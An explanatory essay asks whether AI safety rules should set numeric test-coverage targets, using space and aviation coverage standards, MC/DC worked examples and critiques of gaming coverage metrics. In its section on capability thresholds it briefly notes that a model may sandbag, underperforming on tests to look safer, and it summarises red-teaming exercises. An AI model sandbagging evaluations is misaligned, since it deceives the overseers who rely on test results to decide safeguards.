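# Should AI safety rules require numeric test coverage? Lessons from the 100% coverage targets in safety-critical software standards

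## What test coverage measures in software and in AI testing

Test coverage is the share of something, usually a program's code, that a set of tests has exercised. Engineers who write software for aircraft and spacecraft use it to judge whether they have tested enough, and their standards set a minimum for the most critical programs. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations, publishes one such standard, *Space engineering Software* (2025). It requires suppliers to reach 100% coverage of certain parts of the code wherever a failure would have the worst consequences. NASA's *SWE-219*, a page of its software engineering handbook, requires 100% coverage, by a strict measure, of every safety-critical component.

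Most of what AI developers do to manage risk is still voluntary, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements. Whether those requirements should also set a minimum percentage of something that developers must test depends largely on what is being counted. An engineer can say exactly what that is for space software, but AI testers use "coverage" to mean several different things. The difference is easiest to see in a program small enough to test completely.

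### One thruster command, eight combinations

A spacecraft's software might fire a thruster if the thruster is armed (A) and either ground control has sent a command to fire (B) or the onboard computer has detected the craft drifting off course (C). The program would have one "if" statement, with the condition A and (B or C), and one instruction beneath it to fire the thruster.

A, B and C are conditions, which means true-or-false expressions with no "and" or "or" inside them. The whole expression, A and (B or C), is a decision, because the program takes one path or another according to its value. Three conditions can combine in eight ways. Writing T for true and F for false, in the order A, B, C, gives this list:

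| Test (A, B, C) | Should the thruster fire? | Measures that use this test |
|---|---|---|
| TTF | Yes | Statement coverage, decision coverage, MC/DC |
| FTF | No | Decision coverage, MC/DC |
| TFF | No | MC/DC |
| TFT | Yes | MC/DC |
| TTT | Yes | None |
| FTT | No | None |
| FFT | No | None |
| FFF | No | None |

Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests run at least once. A single test, TTF, is enough for 100% because the program evaluates the "if", finds it true and fires. Suppose the programmer typed "or" where "and" belonged, so that the thruster fires if A or B or C. The faulty program still fires on TTF, as it should, so the test misses the mistake even though coverage is 100%. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and two colleagues (2001) work through a similar mistake in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* and conclude that statement coverage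 is at best a minimal requirement. The four came from NASA, Rockwell Collins, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration, and had built or certified such systems.

Decision coverage is the share of decisions that have come out both true and false across the tests. (The ECSS definition also requires the tests to use every entry to and exit from the program.) Full decision coverage here requires a second test, FTF, in which the thruster should stay off. The mistyped program fires it anyway, so the tester finds the fault. But if the programmer made the cruder mistake of leaving out B and C, writing "if A, fire", the program would still pass both tests. In flight, it would fire the thruster as soon as anyone armed it.

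Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes that particular hole. On top of decision coverage, the tester has to show that each condition can by itself change the outcome. That means finding, for every condition, two tests that differ in that condition alone and end differently:

- For A, the pair is TTF and FTF. Only the arming changes, and the thruster goes from firing to silent.
- For B, the pair is TTF and TFF. Only the ground command changes, with the same effect.
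- For C, the pair is TFF and TFT. Only the drift signal changes, and the thruster goes from silent to firing.

TTF and TFF each belong to two pairs, so four tests are enough. The "if A, fire" program now fails because it fires on TFF.

NASA's *7.21*, another page of the handbook, uses the same logical form for a different requirement (store the current time if the mode is standby and the status is enabled or active) and gives the general rule. A decision with *n* conditions needs *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, against 2ⁿ for every combination. The difference is trivial with three conditions but grows quickly. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of about 20,000 logic expressions in five avionics units from 1995. About 81% had a single condition, for which MC/DC takes two tests, the same as decision coverage. Two had 36 conditions or more. At a hundred tests a second, running every combination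 of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while the 37 tests for MC/DC would take under half a second.

The thruster's four tests cover only half of its truth table. If a programmer omits the brackets from A and (B or C), the rule becomes (A and B) or C in many programming languages, and drift alone fires the thruster even when nobody has armed it. This faulty program still gives the right answer on TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT. The same three pairs of tests isolate its three conditions, so it also reaches 100% MC/DC. Only FTT or FFT would expose the fault. For a decision this small, it is sensible to run all eight tests.

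### What a coverage figure leaves out

Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure, not a kind of test, and they dislike the phrase "MC/DC testing" because it blurs the two. A coverage tool counts which parts of the program ran, but someone still has to decide whether the thruster did the right thing. An engineer could run all four tests without ever checking whether the thruster fired and still get 100% on all three measures. NASA therefore tells developers to make sure both that the tests exercise the code and that the code works correctly. Even then, NASA's *SWE-189* warns that executing the code does not mean it has been tested in every situation, as the missing brackets show.

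*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. Formally, it is a function that takes a sequence of inputs and observed responses and returns true or false, though it may be undefined for some sequences and so give no verdict. The paper also allows for a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 when certainty is impossible or impractical. When no specification or automatic check is adequate, the last resort is a person who knows roughly what the program should do. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* divides oracles' mistakes into misses, where a faulty program passes, and false alarms, where a correct one fails.

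For the thruster, the oracle is the written requirement, which determines the "yes" and "no" entries in the table before anyone runs the program. If a tester instead worked out the expected results by reading the program with the missing brackets, they would write "fires" for FTT, the thruster would fire, and the test would pass despite the error. Hayhurst and colleagues warn of this bias in tests written from source code, and add that such tests cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented. If the thruster was supposed to stay off below a certain fuel reserve and the programmer forgot to include that rule, there would be no statement for a test to miss, and coverage would stay at 100%. Aviation and space standards therefore prefer requirements-based tests, which engineers derive from what the software must do rather than from how it was written.

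Every coverage percentage also has a denominator, the list of items that count as 100%. For source code, a tool can list the statements, decisions and conditions, and two engineers who follow the same counting rules will get the same list. But the list still depends on how the code is written. The programmer could have written the thruster decision as (A and B) or (A and C), which behaves identically in all eight cases. ECSS counts each occurrence of a condition separately, so this version has four conditions instead of three. A compiler can also turn one source statement into several machine instructions, so coverage of the source can differ from coverage of the machine code.

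Tests may also miss some code. NASA gives four explanations: a requirement is missing, a test is missing, nobody needs the code, or the code is for another configuration of the product. People have to decide whether to include that last kind in the denominator. These complications affect how people count the code, but the code is finite and everyone can inspect it.

### What "coverage" means when people test AI

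Bengio and colleagues define an AI evaluation as a systematic assessment of an AI system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after release. It is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan and the United States, distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking and does not cover it. The difference matters for coverage because a red team may invent its attacks as it goes instead of working through a list of items, as a benchmark does.

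When red teamers talk about coverage, they rarely mean coverage of code. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the aim of getting a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", meaning every way the system might do damage. Three public exercises reported in the paper, all from late 2024, show how differently people can divide up that surface.

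In one red-teaming exercise, 457 people enrolled to attack three language models in three usage scenarios. The aim was to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser produce factual errors or nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide give away plots. In another, held at a security conference, two teams attacked models and applications from four owners and looked for failures in six risk categories. The third, run with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for bias across nine countries and languages. So the denominator was a list of scenarios in the first exercise, risks in the second, and countries and languages in the third. Red teamers also sort their work by type of attack, and there are published catalogues of these types.

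Coverage could also be measured across conditions of use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to match how people will use the model, including prompt format, interaction style and task difficulty. An evaluator could test a customer-service bot in every risk category with single, tidy questions and find that it behaves well, without ever testing it in a long conversation with an irritated customer.

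The number of possible combinations is the product of the lengths of these lists. A developer that recognised six risk categories, nine languages, ten types of attack and three usage scenarios would have 1,620 combinations. A team that tried one prompt for each risk category, six in all, could truthfully report 100% coverage of risk categories after testing less than 0.4% of the combinations. The thruster example had the same gap between covering each condition and covering every combination, but its full table had only eight rows, few enough to write out.

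The larger difference is that a program's code determines which statements there are to count, whereas people have to choose the risk categories for an AI test. Kennedy and colleagues repeat the criticism that in-house red teams favour the developer's own classification of harms over the ones that users would draw up. Two companies could truthfully report full coverage of different lists, so an evaluator should at least publish the list. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for something similar, a statement of what the evaluation covers and an acknowledgement of what it excludes. As for a shared standard, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced a draft guide, described consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge.

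The test oracle, the means of judging whether an output is correct, is also less reliable in AI testing than in software testing. No written requirement settles in advance whether a given travel plan is nonsensical or a piece of dietary advice is harmful, so a human grader or another language model decides. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking any automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that the decision to automate can lead evaluators to favour behaviours that a machine can score easily, which would shrink the set of behaviours over which coverage is calculated.

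### Three numbers that a rule could set

Proposals for "quantitative" AI safety rules can mean quite different things, and arguments about them go wrong when people mix the numbers up.

A coverage threshold is the minimum amount of testing a developer must do, such as testing every risk category or running at least fifty prompts in each language. A pass-rate threshold is the minimum share of those tests that the system must pass. Red teamers usually set a maximum attack success rate instead, which limits the share of attempts that produce the harmful behaviour.

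Space engineers seldom need to distinguish coverage from pass rate because ECSS sets both. It also requires suppliers to verify that test results match the expected results, so the pass mark is in effect 100% too. A language model can meet one threshold and fail the other. A rule might require fifty red-team prompts in each of nine languages and allow an attack success rate of at most 5%. If one developer runs all 450 prompts and gets 90 harmful answers, it meets the coverage threshold but fails the other, with an attack success rate of 20%. If a second developer runs 100 prompts in English only and gets no harmful answers, its attack success rate is 0%, but it has tested only one of the nine languages. Anyone who saw only the success rates would prefer the second system, even though there is much less evidence that it is safe.

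A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. These thresholds are central to what Bengio and colleagues call Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, documents in which a developer commits to particular safety measures if its systems reach a predefined level. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. A high score on a capability test is unwelcome to the developer because it brings extra duties. A model can look safer than it is if the evaluation is careless or if the model sandbags, meaning that it performs below its real ability on a test. A developer could have a precise capability threshold but no rule about how widely to test for it.

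The dispute over numeric coverage is about whether to require a minimum. Supporters argue that without one, developers can stop testing wherever it suits them and nobody outside can object. Opponents argue that developers will write tests to reach the figure, an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for its value. Those in between would have developers measure and report coverage, along with the list the percentage is based on, but would set no minimum.

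## The case for a required number: how safety standards use 100% coverage

The strongest case for a required number comes from industries that have used one for decades. Aviation has had coverage requirements since at least 1992, when the standard DO-178B was published, and NASA and the European space industry now have similar ones. Much of the case depends on what engineers must do when coverage is below 100%, which the percentage alone doesn't show.

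### What the European space standard requires

ECSS sorts software into criticality categories, from A, where a failure would have the worst consequences, down to D. Clause 5.8.3.5 of its software standard, in the revision of 30 April 2025, sets these values:

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage of the source code | 100% | 100% | Agreed with customer | Agreed with customer |
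| Decision coverage of the source code | 100% | 100% | Agreed with customer | Agreed with customer |
| MC/DC of the source code | 100% | Agreed with customer | Agreed with customer | Agreed with customer |
| Object code coverage, if engineers cannot trace object code to source code | 100% | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

When the coverage target is "agreed", the supplier must still settle a value with the customer, such as a space agency, and then measure coverage against it. The value may be low, though, and two suppliers may end up with different ones.

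The last row concerns object code, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. Some compiler settings make a program run faster by rearranging it so heavily that nobody can match each instruction to its source line. A supplier of category A software who cannot verify that match must also measure coverage of the object code.

To reach the required figures, the supplier tests single units of code, units working together and the finished software, and measures which code the tests execute. If the figure falls short, a note to the clause allows the supplier to make up the difference with additional requirements-based tests, inspection or analysis. If the supplier claims that running tests cannot achieve the percentage, the clause requires it to justify that claim, and then to analyse or inspect the remaining code, or review its design, to establish that the code would behave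 as expected.

Good programs often contain code of this kind because they check for things that should never happen. If a spacecraft has ten operating modes, numbered 0 to 9, a careful programmer adds a branch for any other value in case a fault corrupts the memory. No ordinary input triggers that branch, but a tester can sometimes trigger it by deliberately corrupting the value. Otherwise, an engineer has to read the code to work out what it would do.

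In practice, 100% statement coverage means that the supplier has accounted for every statement, even if a few have never run in a test. Suppose a category B program has 10,000 statements and the first round of tests executes 9,700. The supplier writes more tests from the requirements, which execute another 260, and deletes 25 unneeded statements. The supplier then shows that tests cannot reach the last 15, and engineers inspect those. Tests have executed 9,960 of the 9,975 remaining statements, or about 99.8%, but the program still meets the 100% requirement.

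### Aviation tests the requirements first

DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, grades aircraft software by level. Level A is for software whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing. Level A software needs MC/DC, levels A and B need decision coverage, and levels A to C need statement coverage. The table of objectives contains no percentages, only the requirement that coverage "is achieved", which engineers take to mean 100%.

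Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements, check that every requirement has tests, and only then measure how much of the code those tests executed. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) describes this last step as a way to show that the tests are adequate or to provide the data to improve them.

Each check catches something the other cannot. Requirements-based tests can show that a program does what it should, but they are poor at showing that it does nothing else, because nobody writes a requirement for an unwanted function. Any such function is probably in code that the tests never ran. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the official explanation that the drafters of DO-178B added coverage analysis as a feasible way to look for unintended functions.

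The order also limits how an engineer can raise the figure. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the changes between the two versions, DO-178C made it explicit that only requirements-based tests count towards code coverage. An engineer who finds an unexecuted line therefore cannot simply invent an input that runs it. They have to find out which of the four explanations for untested code applies, because each has its own remedy:

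- If a test is missing, the engineer writes it.
- If a requirement is missing, the team adds it and then tests against it.
- If nobody needs the line, it is dead code and the team removes it. DO-178C widened this category to "extraneous code", meaning anything left in by mistake, whether or not it can run. A team may leave such code in its source files only if it can show that the code is absent from the final executable and that procedures will keep it out of later releases.
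- If the line is for another configuration, it is deactivated code. The team has to trace it to a requirement, to show that it is there on purpose, and prevent anything from switching it on by accident.

This investigation can expose a fault even when every test has passed. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a requirement that an output be true when A is true and exactly one of B and C is true. The programmer types B in place of A. In the notation used for the thruster, the four requirements-based tests are FFT, TFF, TTF and TTT. The correct outputs are false, false, true and false, and the faulty program produces all four.

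These tests would achieve full MC/DC on a correct program, in a looser form that DO-178C permits. In this form, other conditions may change between two tests if the logic shows that they could not have caused the difference in outcome. The tests do not achieve full MC/DC on the faulty program. Its output is false whenever B is false, so they cannot show the "exactly one" check working in those cases. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to find the missing test might choose TFT, where the output should be true. The program returns false, which reveals the mistake.

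### What engineers found in one satellite's gaps

Companies seldom publish what they find when they investigate coverage gaps. *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) is one public account. HETE-2 was a small satellite that MIT was developing for NASA to study gamma-ray bursts. About 6,000 lines of code controlled which way it pointed. The testers first checked this software against its specification, then measured MC/DC coverage and wrote more tests for what the first ones had missed.

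Most of the gaps were in code for handling errors. No test had simulated a failed magnetometer, for example, so the logic for choosing between the main instrument and its backup had never run in full. When the testers fed in a bad magnetometer selection, the program crashed. The specification never mentioned the checks for an implausible voltage or for a clock that had jumped backwards, so those were untested too. One function for limiting the current to the satellite's magnetic coils turned out to be unnecessary because another part of the program already limited it.

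The most instructive gap involved the solar paddles. An early version of the program recorded them as 0 when stowed and 1 when deployed. The developers later switched to one bit per paddle, so four deployed paddles gave the value 15, but some of the code still checked whether the value was 1. That code therefore kept using the figures for stowed paddles after all four had deployed. The two sets of figures were similar enough that the simulated flights looked normal, and the testers noticed the error only because they could not make the condition true.

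Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson say that one program is not enough to show whether the effort is worthwhile in general, which would take larger studies. But HETE-2 shows how engineers should respond to a coverage gap under the standards. If the team had stopped after the specification tests, it would have launched with the paddle error.

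### Waivers at NASA, recommendations for cars

On paper, NASA's SWE-219 is stricter than the European standard. It requires 100% MC/DC for every safety-critical component in the classes of project it covers, however small the project. NASA calls complete coverage of such code "non-negotiable", but it allows waivers. To get one, a project must document the gap, assess the risk and get approval from NASA's technical authorities, who are independent of the project's management. One sample waiver allows a component to have 96.5% coverage. Another accepts about ten untestable lines of navigation code because a different component repeats the same checks.

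ECSS and NASA also accept different reasons for not reaching 100% coverage through testing. ECSS accepts analysis in place of tests only when the supplier can justify why tests cannot achieve the required percentage. NASA's assurance staff may also accept an argument that the risk does not justify the cost of more coverage. NASA is even more lenient about purchased software. It notes that projects commonly fail to reach 100% MC/DC on a commercial operating system such as VxWorks and often rely on the vendor's certification and testing instead, although the project remains responsible for the risk.

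The standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, leaves more to judgement. Its software part is currently in its second edition (ISO, 2018). The standard grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A, the least demanding, to D. Verifysoft's *ISO 26262 Road Vehicles*, a page from a company that sells coverage tools, lists MC/DC as "highly recommended" at level D and "recommended" at the other three. The manufacturer must add tests or provide a rationale if its coverage is "considered insufficient".

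That wording seems to depend on somebody judging the coverage insufficient. LHP, a consultancy, reads the standard more strictly, as requiring either 100% coverage or a rationale for why the gap does not threaten the safety goals. On that reading, the standard is fairly close to ECSS in practice, since both require an explanation for whatever the tests leave out.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, also works through recommendations. It defines four safety integrity levels by how often a safety function may fail. According to LDRA, another tool vendor, engineers choose their methods for each level from tables that grade techniques from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". NASA's handbook overstates the rules when it describes ISO 26262, IEC 61508, and DO-178B at levels A and B as "requiring" MC/DC. ISO 26262 only recommends MC/DC for cars, and DO-178B requires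 it only at level A.

### Why fix the number at 100%

Advocates can defend a required coverage number without claiming that it measures quality. Hayhurst and colleagues wrote in 2001 that nobody had yet defined an objective test measure of software quality, and that the statistical methods used for physical devices do not apply to software. Engineers cannot test every possible input, so they need some other basis for deciding when to stop, and coverage is at least something they can count.

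The first argument for requiring 100% is that it leaves no code unexamined. NASA writes of eliminating "blind spots" and points out that untested code may behave unpredictably in rare conditions, such as an emergency. A minimum of 90% would let the team choose which tenth to leave out, and a busy team would probably leave out whatever was hardest to test. On HETE-2, the hardest code to test was largely the code for dealing with failures, which a satellite may not need for years but which must work the first time it is needed.

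NASA also cites the Mars Polar Lander. It says the lander was lost when an untested software condition shut down the descent engines too early, and that MC/DC would have prevented this. That overstates what coverage can guarantee. MC/DC would have made engineers exercise each condition in the decision, but it would not have revealed a situation that nobody had thought to put in the requirements.

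Another argument for requiring 100% is that it treats suppliers equally. NASA describes 100% as a standard benchmark that makes all teams evaluate their code the same way. If the figure were negotiable, a supplier who bargained well could do less testing than a competitor and offer a lower price. A 100% requirement is also easier to defend because it leaves no omissions to justify, while a regulator who chose 85% would have to explain why 84% was unsafe.

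But equal treatment depends on everyone counting coverage the same way. Arregui (2023) pointed out in the presentation *Methodology and Tooling to Promote Flight Software to ECSS Category A* that the European standard still described the strict form of MC/DC, in which only one condition may change between two tests. Aviation authorities had accepted the looser form since 2001. Two suppliers could therefore both report 100% after doing different amounts of work.

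A fixed minimum also protects testing when a project runs late. Hayhurst and colleagues list detailed work late in the project, on a compressed schedule, among the common problems with verification. A manager who has fallen behind can cut an open-ended test programme short without anyone outside the project noticing. This is harder under ECSS, because the supplier has to produce a coverage report at the critical design, qualification and acceptance reviews. At NASA, a manager who wants to skip the last few per cent needs a signature from someone who is not bound by the project's deadline. If HETE-2 had been short of time and not required to measure coverage, the coverage work, which took 40% of the testing effort, would have been an obvious thing to cut.

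Finally, coverage is easy to audit. An inspector must understand the software to judge whether its tests are "adequate", but a tool can calculate coverage and list every line the tests missed. NASA tells small projects that a one-page summary of the tool's results may be enough.

The inspector has to trust the coverage tool. A study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, tried a set of test programs on three coverage tools and found anomalies in all three. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that some tools can handle only a limited number of conditions and may ignore a large expression, so the percentage could leave out the most complicated decision in the program. They therefore also advise certification authorities to review the tool itself. This adds work to the audit, though the total is probably still less than judging every test on its merits.

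### Difficulties with category A

Engineers have long complained about the strictest requirements. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites an industry survey in which many aviation developers called MC/DC difficult to achieve and exorbitantly expensive. The cost depends heavily on how people write the code. In the HETE-2 software, only 11% of decisions combined several conditions, and Dupuy and Leveson found MC/DC not much harder to achieve than decision coverage.

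In Europe, the more basic problem is inexperience. Arregui, an engineer at the company GTD, had worked since 2022 under a European Space Agency contract on a method for raising category B software to category A. He told the audience that software engineers were not used to meeting the requirements or producing the evidence, and that the product assurance staff who check their work were not used to interpreting that evidence or asking the right questions.

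He gave two examples from spacecraft that carry or support people. For one unit of the Automated Transfer Vehicle, a cargo ship to the International Space Station, the developers had measured a weaker kind of coverage on the object code and had not measured MC/DC. For a unit of the service module that Europe supplies for NASA's Orion capsule, the project had required programmers to split every compound decision into simple ones.

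Splitting a decision into simpler ones makes 100% coverage easier to reach but less informative. Arregui's example is the decision (a and b) or (c and d), which needs four tests to satisfy the looser form of MC/DC. A programmer can replace it with two "if" statements, one for (a and b) and one for (c and d), each of which sets the result to true. The program behaves the same, but three tests are now enough: one with all four conditions true, one with only a and c true, and one with only b and d true. If someone later deletes the second "if" by mistake, all three tests still pass. Arregui calls coding standards that force programmers to write this way "cheating on MC/DC".

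Tests that cover all of the source code can still miss parts of the object code. Arregui shows a short loop whose source code can be fully covered with one test. Compiler optimisation adds a branch to the object code, so full coverage there takes two tests. Compilers also insert functions of their own. On one type of processor used in spacecraft, when a line of code computes the remainder of a division between two large integers, the compiler adds a call to a library function that is not in the project's design and that the project's engineers neither wrote nor reviewed.

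GTD's method includes free tools for finding such code, but Arregui admits that they rely on information from the compiler, which engineers of category A software ought to distrust. He suggests cross-checking with a second compiler. He also wants development rules to forbid programmers from rewriting code so that it contains only simple decisions. He would keep the 100% requirement and add rules about how suppliers may reach it, which implies that a supplier can reach 100% without doing the testing the requirement is meant to guarantee.

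### What advocates would carry over to AI

The space standard reserves its strictest coverage figures for software whose failure would have the worst consequences. An AI rule could likewise require full coverage only above a capability threshold. A developer whose model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon would have to reach full coverage of the relevant tests, while the maker of a film and television guide could agree on a lower figure with whoever oversees it.

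The aviation standard also puts requirements first. An AI developer would list what the system must and must not do, and in which languages and uses, before anyone wrote a prompt, and testers would work from that list. China's standard for generative AI already sets minimum numbers of test questions, but advocates of the aviation approach would care at least as much about what developers must do about the untested parts of the list.

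The earlier example had 1,620 combinations of risk category, language, type of attack and usage scenario. Suppose one type of attack hides instructions in an image, but the travel adviser, one of the three scenarios, accepts only text. That rules out 54 combinations, one for each of the six risk categories in each of the nine languages. The developer could account for all 54 at once by showing that users cannot submit images, much as an aircraft supplier shows that nothing can switch on deactivated code.

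Other gaps would require more work. If nobody had tried a long, manipulative conversation in Portuguese, a tester would have to try one. If testers had skipped questions about week-long fasts because nobody had decided how the meal planner should answer them, the developer would have found a missing requirement. Without a rule like this, the developer might not notice the omission until a user asked about such a fast.

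The comparison with AI is weaker at the next step, finding what the list left out. Aviation engineers check their requirements against the code, which exists whether or not anyone thought of the right requirements. This check revealed the paddle error on HETE-2. AI testers have nothing similar to check a list of risks against unless they can find something inside the model to count. Until they do, a harm that the developer never thought of would leave no gap to investigate.

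Advocates would also need to decide who approves the exceptions. A space supplier answers to a customer who knows the mission and can refuse delivery, and a NASA project answers to technical authorities outside its own management. An AI company that releases a chatbot to the public has millions of customers who cannot inspect a coverage report before release. A regulator or an independent evaluator would have to review the exceptions for them, with enough access to judge the company's explanations and the power to reject them.

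## The case against a required number: tests written to satisfy the measure

Many programmers outside the certified industries would drop the requirement that Arregui wants to keep. Most of them find coverage tools helpful, but they think tests get worse once a manager or a regulator requires a specific number.

### What Fowler and Marick object to

The programmer Martin Fowler (2012), in *Test Coverage*, recommends using coverage to find untested code, and he takes a figure below about half as a sign of trouble. But once a team has a target, he writes, people will try to reach it, and they can get a high number with poor tests. He would expect careful testers to reach coverage in the upper 80s or 90s. Anything close to 100% would make him suspect that somebody was writing tests "to make the coverage numbers happy".

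Marick (1997), in *Classic Testing Mistakes*, called it "a grave danger" that coverage is concrete, objective and easy to measure. NASA and other advocates like coverage for much the same qualities. Managers turn such a number into a performance goal, and testers judged by it will look for the fastest way to raise it. They then have less time to design tests around likely bugs, and no reason to go back over code that already counts as covered. In the worst cases, Marick says, testers would never do load testing, which checks how a program handles heavy use, because it adds little or no coverage.

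Marick's best evidence comes from another essay, "How to Misuse Code Coverage", which *The Problem With Code Coverage Metrics* (Umer, 2016) quotes at length. When Marick spoke to organisations that required, say, 85% coverage before shipping a product, he sometimes asked how many people had got substantially higher. A few usually had, but everybody else was right around 85%. He doubted that they had all run out of worthwhile tests at the same point, and suspected that they had tested until they reached the number and then stopped with relief. The story suggests that people were aiming for the required number, but it doesn't show that the rule did any harm, since the same people might have stopped at 60% without it.

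Umer also describes managing a team that kept delivering software with bugs. Its test coverage was 76%, which didn't look alarming, but one small test accounted for 40% because it ran a high-level routine that called much of the rest of the program. That test used only correct inputs, never missing or wrong ones. The team had left the tests to a junior developer while the senior staff wrote the product. Umer had everyone learn to write better tests, without mentioning coverage, and the number of bugs fell significantly. If the team had been chasing a 90% target, it could have reached it faster by adding another test or two of the same kind.

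James Shore goes further than Fowler in *Don't Measure Unit Test Code Coverage* and would rather not measure coverage at all. He calls it a distraction at best, but acknowledges that one team used it to turn around an old, troubled program.

### Reaching 100% without testing better

The simplest trick is to leave out the assertions, the lines in a test that compare the actual result with the expected one. Fowler calls this "assertion-free testing". Suppose the programmer reversed the thruster's logic, so that it fires when it should stay off and vice versa. Each condition still changes the outcome by itself, so the thruster's four tests still reach 100% MC/DC, and without assertions they all pass.

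Tests written to satisfy the measure can find almost no faults except crashes. Finding crashes has some value, since the extra tests on HETE-2 did crash the program, but a program with its logic backwards can run without crashing. Wayne Roseberry of Microsoft has published real coverage reports showing 100% for tests he considers entirely useless.

A team can also use a tool to analyze the program and find inputs that will cover it. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues did this with a model checker, a program that tries to prove or disprove statements about other software. The tester enters a statement such as "B can never change the outcome", and the model checker searches for inputs that disprove it. Those inputs become tests. Gay and colleagues think some testers will inevitably work this way wherever a rule requires coverage, because a tool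 can target any measure of whether testing is adequate.

The tool can find inputs, but it cannot determine what the program should do with them. A tool could reach 100% MC/DC on the thruster program with the missing brackets by using TTF, FTF, TFF and FTT, and FTT happens to expose the fault to anyone who compares the result with the requirement. But if the tool records the program's actual output as the expected result, the test will pass despite the fault and fail only if somebody fixes it.

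Engineers in the certified industries also dislike tests written only to raise coverage. Rapita Systems, which sells coverage tools for avionics, wrote in 2013 that blindly generating tests for the last few per cent of MC/DC is arguably pointless. Nobody learns anything useful unless the tests are linked to the requirements and their output is checked. The company was researching a better use for test generators, in which the tool generates an input only for code that the existing tests miss, and an engineer then compares the input and output with the requirements. The engineer should find either a missing test or something wrong with the code.

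Programmers can also change the program to suit the measure. Arregui's example of "cheating on MC/DC" replaced one decision with two "if" statements, but a milder change also works. The thruster's programmer could store the value of B or C in a variable called "request", then write "if A and request, fire". The program behaves as before, but three tests (TTF, TFF and FFT) now reach 100% MC/DC because the tool considers each expression separately. In FFT, the drift signal makes the request true, which counts towards covering C, but the thruster doesn't fire because nobody has armed it.

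None of the three tests includes the case where drift alone fires the thruster. If a later edit accidentally drops C from the request, all three will still pass, and only a new coverage measurement would give any sign of the problem. The original four tests include TFT, which would fail immediately.

In a 2008 study of avionics software, Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl found that tests that fully covered programs written in small steps covered noticeably less of equivalent programs that combined those steps. Programmers often separate a step by storing its value in a variable just to make the code easier to read, so reviewers can't tell from the coverage figure alone whether anyone meant to cheat.

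Finally, a team can raise coverage by marking code as unreachable, or "justified" for some other reason, and leaving it out of the total. If tests execute 900 of a program's 1,000 statements, coverage is 90%. Marking the other 100 as unreachable raises it to 100% without any new tests. Some of those statements may really be unreachable, but it is tempting to include ones that are merely awkward to test, such as the magnetometer code that crashed on HETE-2.

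*Code coverage is a useless target measure* (2015), a post on a programming blog, concludes that nobody should set goals for code coverage. *100% coverage is not that trivial* (2025), by the same blogger, questions a common premise of such arguments, that 100% is easy to reach, which the blogger had once claimed too. The doubt seems fair, especially for MC/DC, because even a test with no assertions needs an input that reaches the code, and finding one can take work. But that difficulty also makes it more tempting to use other tricks to reach the target, such as splitting decisions or excluding code.

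### An honest set of tests that misses a fault

A team that avoids all these tricks can still reach 100% and miss a serious mistake. Suppose the drift signal should become true once the craft has been off course for at least 10 seconds, but the programmer types "more than 10". A tester working from the requirement chooses 3 seconds to make the signal false and 20 seconds to make it true, then runs all four tests and checks the thruster each time. Every result is correct and MC/DC is 100%, but at exactly 10 seconds the thruster stays off when it should fire.

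Marick uses this kind of mistake to show why coverage is not enough. It causes a failure only when a test hits the boundary, just as code that might divide by zero fails only when the divisor is zero. He says most bugs depend on how a line of code runs. In *Flaws in coverage measurement*, Ned Batchelder imagines a loop that fails only when it runs a prime number of times.

The thruster needs a test at exactly 10 seconds. A careful reader of "at least 10" might well think of that test, but it would add nothing to coverage. Marick warns against trimming a large set of tests by discarding those that add no coverage. A team that did so could discard the only test that finds the fault.

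Coverage also can't reveal missing code, such as the rule about the fuel reserve. Google's *Understanding your coverage data* (2008) gives the example of a function that can return success, a recoverable error or a fatal error. The program that calls it handles the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Two tests, one for success and one for the fatal error, give 100% coverage. A third test, for the recoverable error, would expose the bug but looks redundant to anyone who judges tests by coverage.

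### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers put pressure on it to control something. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, and all four can affect both code coverage and AI testing.

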